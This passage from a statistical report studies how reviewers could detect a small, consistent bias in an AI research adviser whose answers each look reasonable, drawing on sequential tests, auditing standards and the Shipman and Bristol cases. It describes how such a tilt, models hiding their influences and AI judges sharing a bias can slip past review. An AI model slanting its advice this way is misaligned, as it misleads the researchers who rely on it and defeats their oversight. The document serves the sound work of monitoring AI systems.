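Rejecting extreme answers also removes some of the drift, even if the reviewer never realises that the adviser is biased. Suppose she replaces every answer more than 1.645σ from the average, on either side, with one from an unbiased adviser. The drift over 400 answers falls from 40σ to about 22σ, because more of the biased adviser's extreme answers are on the kinder side. However, she would be rejecting a tenth of the answers, and she would reject nearly as many from an unbiased adviser. If she rejected only answers more than 3σ from the average,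 which is closer to what reviewers usually mean by an unacceptable answer, the drift would fall only to about 39σ.

A reviewer who suspects that the AI adviser is too optimistic might replace only the extreme answers that favor the method. With the biased adviser this works fairly well, changing a drift of 40σ to about −11σ, a modest overcorrection. But if the adviser is fair, her review creates a drift of about −41σ, or 4.1 points against the method, which is as large as the drift she was trying to prevent. To choose the right policy she needs to know whether the adviser is biased, and she can't learn this from single answers.

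### How well people review

These calculations assume a reviewer who never tires and always applies the same standard. Real reviewers may do worse, especially if the answers change gradually. The best-known experiments on this are now in serious doubt.

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, showed people pictures of jars that each held about $10 in pennies, along with an estimate of how much money was in each jar. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10%. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then estimates of about $14 for six rounds. The other group saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14, then the same final six rounds.

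In the first study, of 76 participants, the group that saw the gradual rise approved 52% of the $14 estimates, compared with 24% in the other group. Participants earned more by approving high estimates, at a small risk of a penalty, so some may have knowingly let them through. In a later study of 65 participants, Gino and Bazerman paid people $1 for every correct judgement. Approvals fell in both groups, but the group that saw the gradual rise still approved more, at 19% compared with 3%. A further study suggested that the participants' own standards had shifted. After twelve rounds, those who had seen the gradual rise estimated on average that a $10 jar held $11.14, while the others estimated $10.23.

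Bazerman no longer stands by the paper's claims. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors describe the data behind their joint papers, that a direct replication he took part in, of one representative study, had not confirmed the original results. He also wrote that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data. The figures are therefore very weak evidence about reviewers.

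Even if the figures were reliable, they would concern a different problem. By the fourth round, the rising estimates were more than 10% too high, so the participants were approving unacceptable answers. In the team's example, every answer is acceptable and the bias stays the same throughout. The arithmetic also doesn't depend on human weakness, because it assumes a reviewer with perfect attention and a fixed standard.

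Miao and colleagues' experiment with assigned beliefs is closer to the team's situation, because its reviewers passed most of the analyses as defensible even though agents with opposing beliefs had reached opposing conclusions. Nobody had asked the reviewers to judge whether an agent was biased, so they hadn't failed at their task.

Human reviewers can also be biased. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* treats systematic error by the people who rate AI answers as an open problem. It proposes studying whether ratings improve when developers give more weight to confident raters, pool several people's ratings of the same answer, or let raters discuss the answer before rating it.

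These measures could make the verdict on each answer more accurate, but they would add little evidence about a tilt. A reviewer doesn't really know what an unbiased adviser would say on average. If she uses her own opinion as the standard, and it varies as much as any competent adviser's, one answer provides 0.0025 nats of evidence, half the earlier figure. Averaging the opinions of ten independent reviewers raises this to about 0.0045 nats. Adding more reviewers can't raise it above 0.005, because the adviser's own answer is still noisy. If the reviewers share a bias, averaging their opinions won't remove it.

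### When the reviewer is also an AI system

A team may have another AI model check its 400 answers. If that judge shares the adviser's bias, its standard will also be shifted 0.1σ in the kinder direction. It will then flag 5% of the biased adviser's answers, the same share that a fair reviewer would expect to flag from a fair adviser.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found a possible case of such a shared bias while studying whether language models describe their own behaviour accurately. The 25 models, from 17 developers, each responded 30 times to 300 questions about habits such as flattering users, refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted detail. Contreras grouped the responses into five traits, then collected 2,500 of the same models' replies to ordinary requests. Three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6,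 GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the replies on the five traits, and no judge rated models from its own developer. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies.

One of the traits was responsiveness, which includes adapting to the user and engaging with the request. Models that described themselves as more responsive tended to get higher ratings from the AI judges (a correlation of 0.53), but the link with people's ratings was much weaker (0.18). The judges and the people agreed fairly well (0.59). If a single quality explained all three measures, the correlation between self-descriptions and people's ratings should be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. Because it was lower, the judges and the models they rated may share something that people don't, perhaps an idea of what a good assistant sounds like.

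The evidence for a shared bias is thin. The gap between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.04, but Contreras tested it without correcting for the other comparisons in the study. The pattern was not clear for any of the other four traits. With only 25 models, chance could also explain why the correlation fell below 0.31. People's ratings were fairly noisy, which weakens any correlation with them, but correcting for noise in the measures raised the 0.18 only to 0.26. The length and formatting of the replies did not explain the gap. Contreras calls the result suggestive, not established.

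If the shared bias is real, comparing several AI judges would not expose it, because they would all make the same mistake. Kohli's panel of nine judges is firmer evidence that models share other kinds of errors. But Finke and Casper found no sign that their judge models favoured their own developers, so a team can't assume that an AI judge has every bias of the model it is checking. Nobody seems to have tested whether judges share a bias in research advice.

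### When a single answer is enough

An adviser sometimes reveals its bias in the reasons it gives. Suppose a biased adviser says in one of every 50 answers that a certain test set would make the method look better, while a fair adviser gives this reason in one of every 5,000. With these invented numbers, a single such remark would multiply the odds that the adviser is biased by 100. This is about 4.6 nats of evidence, roughly 900 times as much as an ordinary answer provides. An answer without the remark would lower the odds by only 2%.

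This depends on the adviser writing down its reasons. Betley and colleagues found that models often leave such influences out of their final answers, so the reviewer would also need to read the reasoning, which may itself be misleading. Asking the AI system whether it is biased is a poor substitute. Across the five traits Contreras studied, the correlation between models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings of their behaviour averaged only 0.09. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less cautious than average, but people rated it as much more cautious than average.

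Omissions are even harder to check. If the reviewer asks the AI system whether an analysis lacks anything important, she can look into any gap it names. But if it says nothing is missing, she can't confirm this without working through the problem herself.

The reviewer can also study how the adviser arrived at its answer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between output-focused evaluation, which examines a piece of work directly, and process-focused evaluation, which examines how someone produced it. For example, a person checking the accuracy of a string theory textbook could work through its equations or find out who wrote it and how. Most real evaluation mixes the two. A researcher who reviews a colleague's paper usually also has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer, but comparable evidence about an AI system is harder to get.

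Carlsmith argues that in automated alignment research generally, evaluating how the work was done becomes more important as people become less able to judge the output. Small biases are an extreme example of this difficulty, because a single answer contains almost no evidence of them.

A reviewer can easily check the prompt that produced an answer. If a colleague's prompt revealed which result the team hoped for, she has some reason to suspect bias before she reads the answer, but she still would not know how large the bias was.

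A record of rejected alternatives can be much stronger evidence. The reviewers in Miao and colleagues' experiment saw only the statistical model that each agent reported, not the other 99 it had tried. An agent that chose without regard to the direction of the result would pick the most favourable of 100 models only 1% of the time. A reviewer who saw from the full record that the agent had reported that model would have good reason to question its choice, even from a single analysis. There is no such record to examine when the adviser's whole task is to score one ambiguous transcript.

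Another kind of process-focused evaluation is to test an AI system on questions that people can check and predict how it will behave on those they can't. If people can check physics problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, harder level, they can train a system on the easiest level and see whether it also does well on the second. Success would be some evidence that it will do well on the third. But a system that had learned to give answers that look right to people would also pass, because answers that look right usually are right at the levels people can check.

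Questions that people can mark reliably tend to have one right answer, which leaves a competent but biased adviser little room to slant its answers. The bias may appear only on questions with a wide range of acceptable answers, where reviewers can't mark an answer right or wrong.

### Answering first and keeping a record

The reviewer can create her own standard by answering each question before she reads the AI system's reply. If she reads a sensible argument for the larger model first, she may find it hard to know what she would have recommended without it. If the AI system suggests something she would never have considered, she can look at that answer more closely.

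But an ordinary disagreement on one question is not evidence of bias, because competent people often disagree. In the team's example, an unbiased reviewer would disagree with both the fair adviser and the biased adviser on about half of the 400 questions. She could not detect the bias by counting disagreements, because the biased adviser's extra kind replies would match her answers as often as they differed from them.

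Of about 200 disagreements with the reviewer, the biased adviser would have given the kinder reply in about 110, and the fair adviser in about 100. The reviewer can see this difference only if she records which way each disagreement went and counts them at the end, which makes her review a pooled one. Her own answers must also be unbiased. If she too gave the kinder reply 55% of the time, the disagreements would split evenly and she would miss the bias.

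Even with an unbiased reviewer and a complete record, 110 kinder replies in 200 disagreements is weak evidence of bias, because a fair adviser would give at least that many about 9% of the time.

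## How much drift builds up before a test on many answers detects it?

The reviewer's count of disagreements gave weak evidence partly because 400 questions are too few and partly because her own answers added noise. Suppose she knows what an unbiased adviser would answer on average to each question, and she pools all the AI system's answers in one test. If the errors in the answers are independent, the test will eventually detect any steady bias. But the team keeps following the answers while she collects evidence, so the drift grows until she has enough to detect the bias.

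### How many answers the test needs

The reviewer scores each answer by how far its effect lies from the unbiased average, and then averages the scores of all n answers. If the errors are independent, this average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. She raises an alarm if it exceeds 1.645σ/√n, which happens by chance 5% of the time with an unbiased adviser. To cross that line 80% of the time, a biased adviser needs a tilt that lies a further 0.84σ/√n above it. The tilt must therefore be at least 2.49σ/√n, and solving for n gives

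n = 6.18 (σ/ε)²

This is the usual formula for a one-sided test of an average, as in Zarathu's online calculator *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Mean*. Here the false-alarm rate is 5% and the power (the chance of detecting a real effect) is 80%.

The AI system in the team's example has a tilt of 0.1σ, so the test needs 618 answers. Among these, a fair adviser would give about 309 kinder replies and the biased one about 340. The reviewer would raise an alarm at 330 kinder replies.

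| Tilt (ε) | Kinder replies per 100 | Answers needed | Drift by then | Drift in the team's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2σ | 60 | 155 | 31σ | 3.1 points |
| 0.1σ | 55 | 618 | 62σ | 6.2 points |
| 0.05σ | 52.5 | about 2,470 | 124σ | 12.4 points |

The smaller the tilt, the more drift builds up before the test detects it. Halving the tilt halves the drift from each answer, but the test then needs four times as many answers, so the total drift doubles. This applies only to programs that run long enough for the test to detect the tilt. At a tilt of 0.05σ, the team's project would end before then, after 400 answers and with a drift of 2 points. The larger drift at detection would matter to a company that relied on the same adviser for years.

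The team's project is too short for a reliable test. The reviewer has a 64% chance of detecting the tilt after 400 answers and a 53% chance after 300, when the drift reaches the 3 points that would lead the team to adopt a useless method.

### The most drift a test can miss

We can also turn the formula around and ask how much harm a tilt can do without being likely to trigger an alarm. In a program of N answers, the test has less than an 80% chance of detecting any tilt below 2.49σ/√N. Over N answers, such a tilt produces a drift of at most

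2.49σ√N

A test on many answers limits undetected drift to an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of answers, N. If a reviewer instead checks answers one at a time and tolerates a lean of up to 0.5σ in each, an adviser could lean by that much every time, and the total drift would grow in proportion to N.

| Answers (N) | Ceiling with a pooled test | Drift allowed by a tolerance of 0.5σ per answer |
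|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50σ | 200σ |
| 10,000 | 249σ | 5,000σ |

At 400 answers the pooled test cuts the possible drift to a quarter, and at 10,000 to a twentieth. But 50σ is still 5 points in the team's example, more than enough to change its decision. If each answer has the same weight as before, the possible drift stays below 3 points only in projects with up to about 145 answers.

The 80% standard is also fairly strict. A tilt that the test would miss more than half the time can cause a drift of at most 1.645σ√N, or 33σ at 400 answers. In the team's example, that is 3.3 points, still slightly above the threshold.

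### When the test needs more answers

These figures hold only if the reviewer knows the unbiased average for every question. In practice, she could ask an independent expert each question and compare the two answers. If the expert's answers vary as much as the AI system's, the variance of the difference is twice as large, and the test needs about 1,240 questions instead of 618. If she compares the AI system's answers with the average of ten independent experts' answers, it needs about 680.

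Shared error is a harder problem because more answers don't remove it. The noise in an average of n answers is σ√([1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n), which follows from the shared-error formula for a sum. As n grows, the noise approaches σ√ρ instead of zero. With ρ at 0.01, a correlation that would be hard even to measure, the noise never falls below 0.1σ. A tilt must be 2.49 times as large as the noise for the test to detect it reliably, so the test would not reliably detect any tilt below about 0.25σ. Its chance of detecting the team's tilt of 0.1σ would never rise above 26%. With ρ at 0.05, the smallest reliably detectable tilt would be about 0.56σ.

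A reviewer who doesn't know about the shared error would instead raise too many false alarms. If she treated 400 answers as independent when ρ was 0.01, she would flag an adviser with no tilt about 23% of the time. With more answers, that rate would approach 50%.

She could still detect a small tilt by testing the adviser on several unrelated projects, because errors shared within one project would differ in the next. With 400 answers from each project and ρ at 0.01, she would need eight projects, or 3,200 answers, to detect a tilt of 0.1σ. This assumes that errors are independent between projects.

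A reviewer who doesn't know whether the bias favours or disfavours the method needs a two-sided test, which uses 1.96 in place of 1.645, as in Chalmers' *Calculation of sample sizes with normal distribution as a model*. This raises the number of answers needed from 618 to 785.

Answers could lean in many other directions, such as towards cheap experiments, the company's own models, popular methods or results that are easy to publish. If the reviewer tested 20 directions at a 5% false-alarm rate each, and the tests were independent, she would get at least one false alarm 64% of the time. To keep the overall rate at 5%, she can test each direction at 0.25%, which raises the critical value from 1.645 to 2.81. She then needs about 1,330 answers, by which point the drift would be 133σ, or 13.3 points. Testing 20 directions therefore takes only about twice as many answers as testing one, but she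 has to list the directions in advance and won't find a bias in one she never considered.

### Reducing the noise with pairs

The number of answers needed is proportional to the square of the noise, so a comparison with a third of the noise needs a ninth of the answers. Counterfactual pairs can reduce the noise this much, because anything peculiar to a question affects both versions and largely cancels in the difference. If the difference between the two answers has a standard deviation of 0.3σ, the test needs about 56 pairs to detect a tilt of 0.1σ. The difference between two unrelated answers would have a standard deviation of 1.41σ, so the answers to the two versions would need a correlation of about 0.955 to reach 0.3σ.

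Such a low figure is possible only if answers can change by small amounts, such as when the AI system rates a transcript from 0 to 100. A choice between two replies either changes completely or stays the same. To produce the team's tilt, at least 5 of every 100 pairs would have to switch, and those switches alone would create noise of about 0.44σ. The test would then need about 118 pairs.

The reviewer can also ask the paired questions separately from the project, so that nobody acts on the answers and no drift builds up during the test. But she can detect only the part of the tilt that the changed detail causes, however many pairs she uses.

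### Testing as the answers arrive

A test with a fixed sample size can detect a bias only after the last answer is in. If researchers instead run it after every new answer and stop as soon as it shows a bias, each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how often this happens when developers monitor an AI judge. In simulated streams with no change, a standard test with a 5% false-alarm limit, repeated at every observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams on one dataset and 67% on another.

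The best known test that allows for repeated looks at the data is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. In the team's example, the reviewer starts with a ratio of 1. A biased adviser gives the kinder reply 55% of the time and a fair one 50%, so she multiplies the ratio by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 after each kinder reply and by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 after each stricter one. If the first three replies are kinder, kinder and stricter, the ratio goes to 1.1, 1.21 and then 1.089.

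She stops and concludes that the adviser is biased if the ratio reaches 16 (the 80% power divided by the 5% false-alarm rate), or that it is fair if the ratio falls to 0.21 (20% divided by 95%). Otherwise she keeps testing. With the expected 220 kinder replies in 400, the ratio would be about 7.4, so she would not yet have a verdict.

A biased adviser would reach one of the limits after about 380 answers on average, and a fair one after about 270, compared with 618 for the fixed test. The average drift from the biased adviser when the test ends is about 3.8 points. The test ends sooner on average because the evidence happens to be clear early in some projects. In a fifth of projects, the test would still classify the biased adviser as fair. That share would rise to about 64% if the tilt were half as large as the reviewer had assumed.

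In a related method, the reviewer never concludes that an adviser is fair. We can think of the ratio as the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets a tenth of the current total on the kinder reply each time. Against a fair adviser, the bets are even, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, however long the betting goes on. The reviewer can therefore check the total after every answer and raise an alarm at 20 dollars. Against the biased adviser, the total would reach 20 dollars after about 600 answers on average. But because the bet is always a tenth of the total, the gambler tends to lose money if the true rate of kinder replies is between 50% and 52.5%, and the alarm may never come even though the adviser is biased.

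Li used this kind of betting test and sized each bet based on the earlier results. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items. After every fifth item, the AI judge scored one of 200 fixed items that people had already scored. These items stayed the same, so any change in their scores had to come from the judge. At item 300, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored at most about 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

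The betting test detected the replacement in 97% of streams on one dataset and 83% on the other, with false alarms in about 3%. But detection was slow. In the main runs, it took a median of about 500 items after the change on the first dataset and 555 on the second, while the new judge kept scoring items. With only 50 fixed items and a check at every twentieth item, the test detected the change in 7% of streams.

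The main limitation for the team is that Li's test detects changes from the judge's starting point. It first measures the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores, then raises an alarm if that gap changes. The team's AI system has been biased since its first answer, so its starting gap would already include the bias.

### Page's cumulative sum

Wald's test stops once it reaches a verdict, but an adviser that was fair in March may be biased in June after its developer updates the model. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed a test for such changes. *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture (Bourazas 2026), explains how it works. The reviewer adds up how far each observation lies above its target. This sum would wander further and further from zero even when nothing was wrong, so she subtracts a small amount k each time and resets the sum to zero whenever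 it goes negative. She raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit h. The best choice of k is half the shift that she wants to detect.

In the team's example, the tilt is 0.1σ, so k is 0.05σ. A kinder reply raises the sum by 1σ − 0.05σ = 0.95σ, and a stricter one lowers it by 1.05σ, though the sum never falls below zero. Two kinder replies followed by two stricter ones would take the sum to 0.95σ, 1.9σ, 0.85σ and 0. The sum can reach the limit only over a long run in which kinder replies clearly outnumber stricter ones.

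To choose the limit, the reviewer needs to know how long the test runs before an alarm. Bourazas gives an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund for observations that follow a bell curve, with k and h in units of σ:

average number of answers before an alarm ≈ (exp[2k(h + 1.166)] − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1) / 2k²

This is the average time to a false alarm. Replacing k with k minus the tilt gives the average time to detect the bias.

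| Limit (h) | Answers per false alarm | Answers to detect a tilt of 0.1σ | Average drift by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25σ | about 2,000 | about 340 | 3.4 points |
| 31σ | about 4,100 | about 450 | 4.5 points |

A limit of 31σ gives a false alarm in roughly 5% of projects with 400 answers. With that limit, the average time to detection is longer than the project, so the team would often finish before the alarm. The delay is long because each answer contains little evidence, and no other test would shorten it much. For the shift it is designed to detect, Page's sum has the shortest average delay of any chart with the same rate of false alarms, as Bourazas notes from a 1986 proof.

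Bourazas illustrates the method with ten simulated samples from a process on target, followed by ten from a process whose average has shifted slightly. No single sample is far enough from the target to look abnormal, but the cumulative sum crosses its limit at the third sample after the shift. The example is unusually favourable to the method. The samples after the shift average about 1.4 standard errors above the target, compared with the 0.45 or so expected from the stated shift. With the same settings, the formula gives an average delay of about 22 samples.

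The bias probably began just after the sum was last at zero, so after an alarm the team would know to re-examine the answers from that point on.

Correlation between neighbouring observations and a larger spread can also cause an alarm without any tilt. In one of Bourazas' cases, a chart designed for a false alarm every 200 observations gave one every 38 when neighbouring observations had a correlation of 0.5. Answers within one conversation could be correlated, since Temkit found that earlier exchanges influence later verdicts. The usual remedy is to model the correlation first and apply the test to the residuals. When the standard deviation doubled but the average stayed the same, the chart raised an alarm after about 15 observations. A model update that made the AI system more erratic could therefore look like the start of a bias.

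Hospitals use tests of this family to monitor doctors, where each outcome is also weak evidence by itself.

### How many essays reveal a grader's bias

The formulas assume that the errors are independent and that the reviewer knows how noisy they are. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, measured how many answers it took to detect a bias in real data. Five open-weight language models (models whose parameters anyone can download) scored three public collections of student essays that people had already scored. The models got either a full description of the scoring criteria or a short prompt with little more than the name of each trait and the scale.

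For each combination of model, trait, prompt and subset of essays, Kucia and colleagues started with five essays and calculated a 95% interval for the average difference between the model and human scores. They added five essays at a time, recalculating the interval, until it excluded zero. The total at that point was the smallest sample that revealed the bias.

The median was 5 essays for two of the collections and 10 for the third, but most of the biases were very large. On one collection, the models scored essays about one point too low on a five-point scale. The table shows some results for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the most accurate of the five models. Each bias is the average over a collection's two subsets.

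| What the model scored | Prompt | Average bias (points) | Essays needed, first subset | Essays needed, second subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Full criteria | −0.95 | 5 | 5 |
| Overall quality | Short | −0.39 | 20 | 20 |
| Organisation | Short | −0.24 | 525 | 25 |
| Overall quality | Full criteria | −0.05 | 515 | 1,460 |
| Content | Full criteria | +0.02 | 340 | not found in 6,508 |

The increase from 5 essays to more than 1,000 is what we would expect from the formula. For overall quality with the full criteria, the reported agreement and spread of the scores imply that the differences between the model's scores and the human scores had a standard deviation of about 0.86 points, so the bias was only about 0.06 standard deviations. A two-sided test with 80% power would need roughly 2,300 essays to detect a bias that small, more than Kucia and colleagues needed in either subset.

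Their method probably makes detection look easier than it is. They stopped at the first interval that excluded zero, so a chance run of essays could end the search early, as with Li's repeated tests. A team that tested only one sample of 515 essays could easily miss the same bias.

The organisation scores needed 525 essays in one subset and 25 in the other, which is another reason not to rely on a single set of questions. Kucia and colleagues also had thousands of essays that people had already scored, an advantage an alignment team would lack. They treated each human score as correct, so they couldn't separate a model's bias from reasonable disagreement among people.

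### When a detectable bias is too small to matter

With enough answers, a test will also detect biases too small to matter. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) encountered this problem when they tested eight typed decision models in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. These models give a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, so they are a cheap way to judge which of two responses is better. The researchers changed details that should not affect the verdict, for instance by swapping the order of the responses or adding a sentence saying that 90% of people preferred the worse one. They also sent the original prompts twice to see how often verdicts changed by chance.

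Their measure of bias is the share of verdicts that changed with the detail, minus the share that changed when they repeated the prompt. Eleven such tests on each of eight models gave 88 results, and 81 were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The models were so consistent that very few changed verdicts were enough for a significant result. Perplexity Decider, for example, repeated almost every verdict, so a note that one of the assistants was a software engineer had a significant effect although it changed only about 2 verdicts in 100. The claim about what most people preferred changed about 26 in 100 for the same model, but a significance test classifies both effects as significant.

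Lukassen and colleagues therefore counted an effect as a bias only if its whole 95% interval lay above a margin of 5 changed verdicts per 100, and 43 of the 88 results met this standard. A margin of 2 would have given 65 biased results and a margin of 10 would have given 30, so the count depends heavily on the margin, which they acknowledge is a matter of judgement.

A margin of 5 in 100 may be sensible for someone who needs a single verdict, but it is too generous for a long project. The AI system in the team's example switches exactly 5 in every 100 replies to the kinder side, which produces the drift of 4 points. Its interval would almost never lie entirely above 5, so under this rule it would usually not count as biased. The two measures differ slightly, because Lukassen and colleagues counted changes in either direction, and opposite changes would partly cancel in a sum.

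A team could instead start from the drift it can accept. To keep the drift under 3 points over 400 answers, the tilt must be below 0.0075 points per answer, or 0.075σ. The reviewer would then test whether the tilt is below that margin, since a failure to find a bias could mean that she had too few answers. The same formula applies, with the margin in place of the tilt. Even if the adviser had no tilt, she would need about 1,100 answers for an 80% chance of showing that its tilt is below the margin, almost three times as many as the project contains.

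## How do auditors, hospitals and courts find bias in decisions that each look reasonable?

Every pooled test needs a figure for how an unbiased adviser would answer on average. In the team's example, we could assume an even split between kinder and stricter replies. Auditors, medical statisticians and judges have had to estimate this average from real records, and the accuracy of their estimate limits how small a bias they can detect.

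### Ten reasonable estimates

Company accounts contain many estimates made by managers, such as how many customers will fail to pay or what a lawsuit will cost. Each estimate usually has a range of reasonable figures. Managers who want to report a higher profit could choose the favourable end of every range, and an auditor who checked the estimates one at a time would find nothing to correct.

The international auditing standard on estimates, *ISA 540 (Revised)*, covers signs of management bias as well as estimates that are wrong. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Under its *AS 2810* (2010), auditors should compare each estimate with the figure the evidence best supports. If each estimate is reasonable by itself but the differences together raise profit, auditors should consider whether management is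 biased. An earlier PCAOB standard gave nearly the same instruction.

Suppose a company reports a profit of $20 million, and its auditor judges that a total error of $1 million would matter to investors. The accounts include ten estimates of future costs. For each one, any figure within $200,000 of the best-supported estimate is reasonable. Management puts every cost at the low end of its range. Each choice raises profit by only $200,000, but together they raise it by $2 million, twice the auditor's threshold.

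AS 2810 also requires auditors to add up all but trivial misstatements and judge their combined effect, as does its international equivalent, ISA 450. But this rule would miss the bias in the ten estimates, because a figure inside the reasonable range ordinarily doesn't count as a misstatement. Even if management had gone $50,000 beyond every range, the auditor would count only the distance to the nearest reasonable figure. That would total $500,000, although the estimates would be a combined $2.5 million away from the best-supported figures. A research team that listed only its AI system's outright mistakes would likewise miss a bias spread across answers that each look reasonable.

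Auditors therefore need the separate rule on bias. An auditor who finds bias should combine its effect with any uncorrected misstatements, then judge whether the accounts as a whole are materially wrong.

Ten estimates are enough in this example because the bias is strong. If unbiased managers were equally likely to land on either side of the best-supported figure, all ten estimates would raise profit only about once in 1,000 cases. But managers who chose the favourable side 55% of the time would most often have five or six of the ten estimates on that side, and an auditor could not tell them apart from unbiased managers on that evidence.

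A bias can also change direction to suit the result management wants. AS 2810 gives the example of estimates that sit at one end of their ranges one year and at the other end the next. If the company moved all ten cost estimates from the low end to the high end in an unusually good year, it would reduce that year's profit by $4 million and could make its earnings look steadier than they were. An auditor who looked only for a consistent bias towards higher profit would miss this.

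Another form of bias is selective correction, in which managers correct only the errors that made profit look too low. The team would introduce a similar bias if it looked for bugs only after disappointing results.

Auditors have two main ways to find an unbiased figure, as the PCAOB's *Audit Focus* explains. They can make their own estimate from their own data and assumptions, or they can compare the company's estimate with later events, such as the settlement of a lawsuit. They also see the accounts as a whole, so they can look for a pattern across all the estimates.

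The rules leave the response to a possible bias largely to the auditor's judgement. AS 2810 does not specify how many estimates must lean the same way to suggest bias, and auditors who suspect it must reconsider the risk of fraud but need not accuse anyone. According to the flowchart in the International Federation of Accountants' *ISA 540 (Revised)*, they should also document any signs of bias and the implications for the audit. This discretion protects honest companies whose estimates lean the same way by coincidence, but it also lets a lenient auditor explain away a real pattern.

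### Harold Shipman's death certificates

Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered patients over more than two decades. A public inquiry identified 215 victims and 45 probable ones. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes an 81-year-old woman who had chest trouble every winter. Shipman visited her at home in January 1986, and her family later found her dead on the sofa. No one concluded that he had killed her until 16 years later.

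Most of his victims were older women, and he signed many of the death certificates himself. A single death would rarely have looked suspicious. The evidence was the number of deaths, which someone checking one certificate at a time would never see. David Spiegelhalter, a statistician at Cambridge, made a similar point to the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025), which examined the murders of babies at another English hospital. He said people can miss changes that build up slowly and also pay too much attention to chance runs of bad outcomes.

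In 2001, Richard Baker compared the number of death certificates that Shipman had signed for people who died at home or in his practice with the number expected based on other local doctors. By 1998, the year of Shipman's arrest, there were 224 more deaths than expected among patients aged 65 or over (175 women and 49 men). Spiegelhalter and Best note that this was almost exactly the number of victims in that age group whom the inquiry later confirmed.

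*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied Wald's test, adjusted for patients' ordinary risk of dying, to Shipman's patients aged 65 and over, and found that it could have raised an alarm in 1985. Spiegelhalter and Best put the date at the end of that year, after at least 64 murders but before 151 of the 215 confirmed ones.

With a different data source and comparison group, however, the alarm would not have come until 1997, 12 years later. Even the earlier date is theoretical, because nobody had data on death rates among individual doctors' patients at the time.

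The number of excess deaths before an alarm also depends on how far a doctor's death rate is above normal. Suppose a doctor's patients would normally have 10 deaths a year. A test designed to detect a doubled rate adds 0.69 to its score for each death, subtracts 1 for each death expected at the normal rate, and raises an alarm at a score of 3 (odds of about 20 to 1). If the doctor has 20 deaths a year, the alarm comes after about nine months and 8 excess deaths. If the doctor has 15, it comes after about seven and a half years and 38 excess deaths, so the smaller bias does more harm before the test detects it, as with the AI adviser.

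### False alarms among family doctors

For the Shipman Inquiry, researchers at Imperial College London tested a monitoring system on the records of 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. Twelve doctors, including Shipman, crossed the alarm limit. An investigation found that a large share of the deaths among the other 11 doctors' patients had occurred in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. If the same proportion held for the 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales, about 290 of them would come under suspicion for innocent reasons.

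Even after the researchers adjusted for patients' ages, the doctors' death rates varied more than 30-fold, and the data contained little else about how ill their patients were. The researchers therefore adjusted the expected rates to allow for differences they couldn't measure. They also proposed a way to set the alarm limit that allowed for the thousands of doctors being tested. False alarms become a severe problem in larger systems. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, 2011) considers how to monitor more than 200,000 indicators for excess deaths. If each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, about 10,000 would raise an alarm by chance.

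Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using such a system only for screening, and investigating each alarm cautiously and in stages. The neonatologist Edile Murdoch wrote in a statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry that the alarm alone would not have shown that Shipman was a murderer. But it would have drawn attention to his patients' death rates about 18 months before anyone raised concerns.

### Heart surgery at Bristol

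The excess deaths at Bristol Royal Infirmary followed heart operations on babies. These operations are dangerous even in good hospitals, so one death is weak evidence about the surgeons. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the sequential test could have raised an alarm at Bristol after the publication of the 1991 national register of heart surgery. Their data on the hospital's operations ran until 1995.

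In this case the unbiased standard came from other hospitals. According to The Independent, Spiegelhalter, who led the statisticians at the public inquiry, said that the other 11 centres were fairly tightly clustered and Bristol clearly stood out. He added that no monitoring system can determine why something happened.

The Bristol Inquiry listed six main existing data sources from the period, including the surgeons' own logs, the hospital's administrative records and the national register. According to *Commissioned Analysis of Surgical Performance Using Routine Data*, these sources were inconsistent and of mediocre quality. But the statisticians concluded that there had been excess deaths among children under one, partly because the different sources gave reasonably consistent results. Agreement between sources is better evidence when they are likely to have different faults, which is often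 not the case when the sources are several AI models.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues also applied the test to a team of heart surgeons in London and found no significant departure from expected performance. This was a useful check that the test didn't raise an alarm about everyone.

### Eleven years of grand jury lists

In March 1972, a grand jury in Hidalgo County, Texas, indicted Rodrigo Partida for burglary with intent to rape. He argued that the county had discriminated against Mexican Americans in choosing its grand jurors, the citizens who decide whether a serious criminal case should go ahead. A judge appointed a few jury commissioners, who chose a list of up to 20 people largely at their own discretion. Ten of the 20 people on Partida's list had Spanish surnames, which does not look obviously unfair.

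In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the US Supreme Court considered all the lists from 1962 to 1972. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population, and the county had summoned 870 people. Random selection would have produced about 688 Mexican Americans, but the lists contained only 339. The standard deviation for random selection is

√(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12

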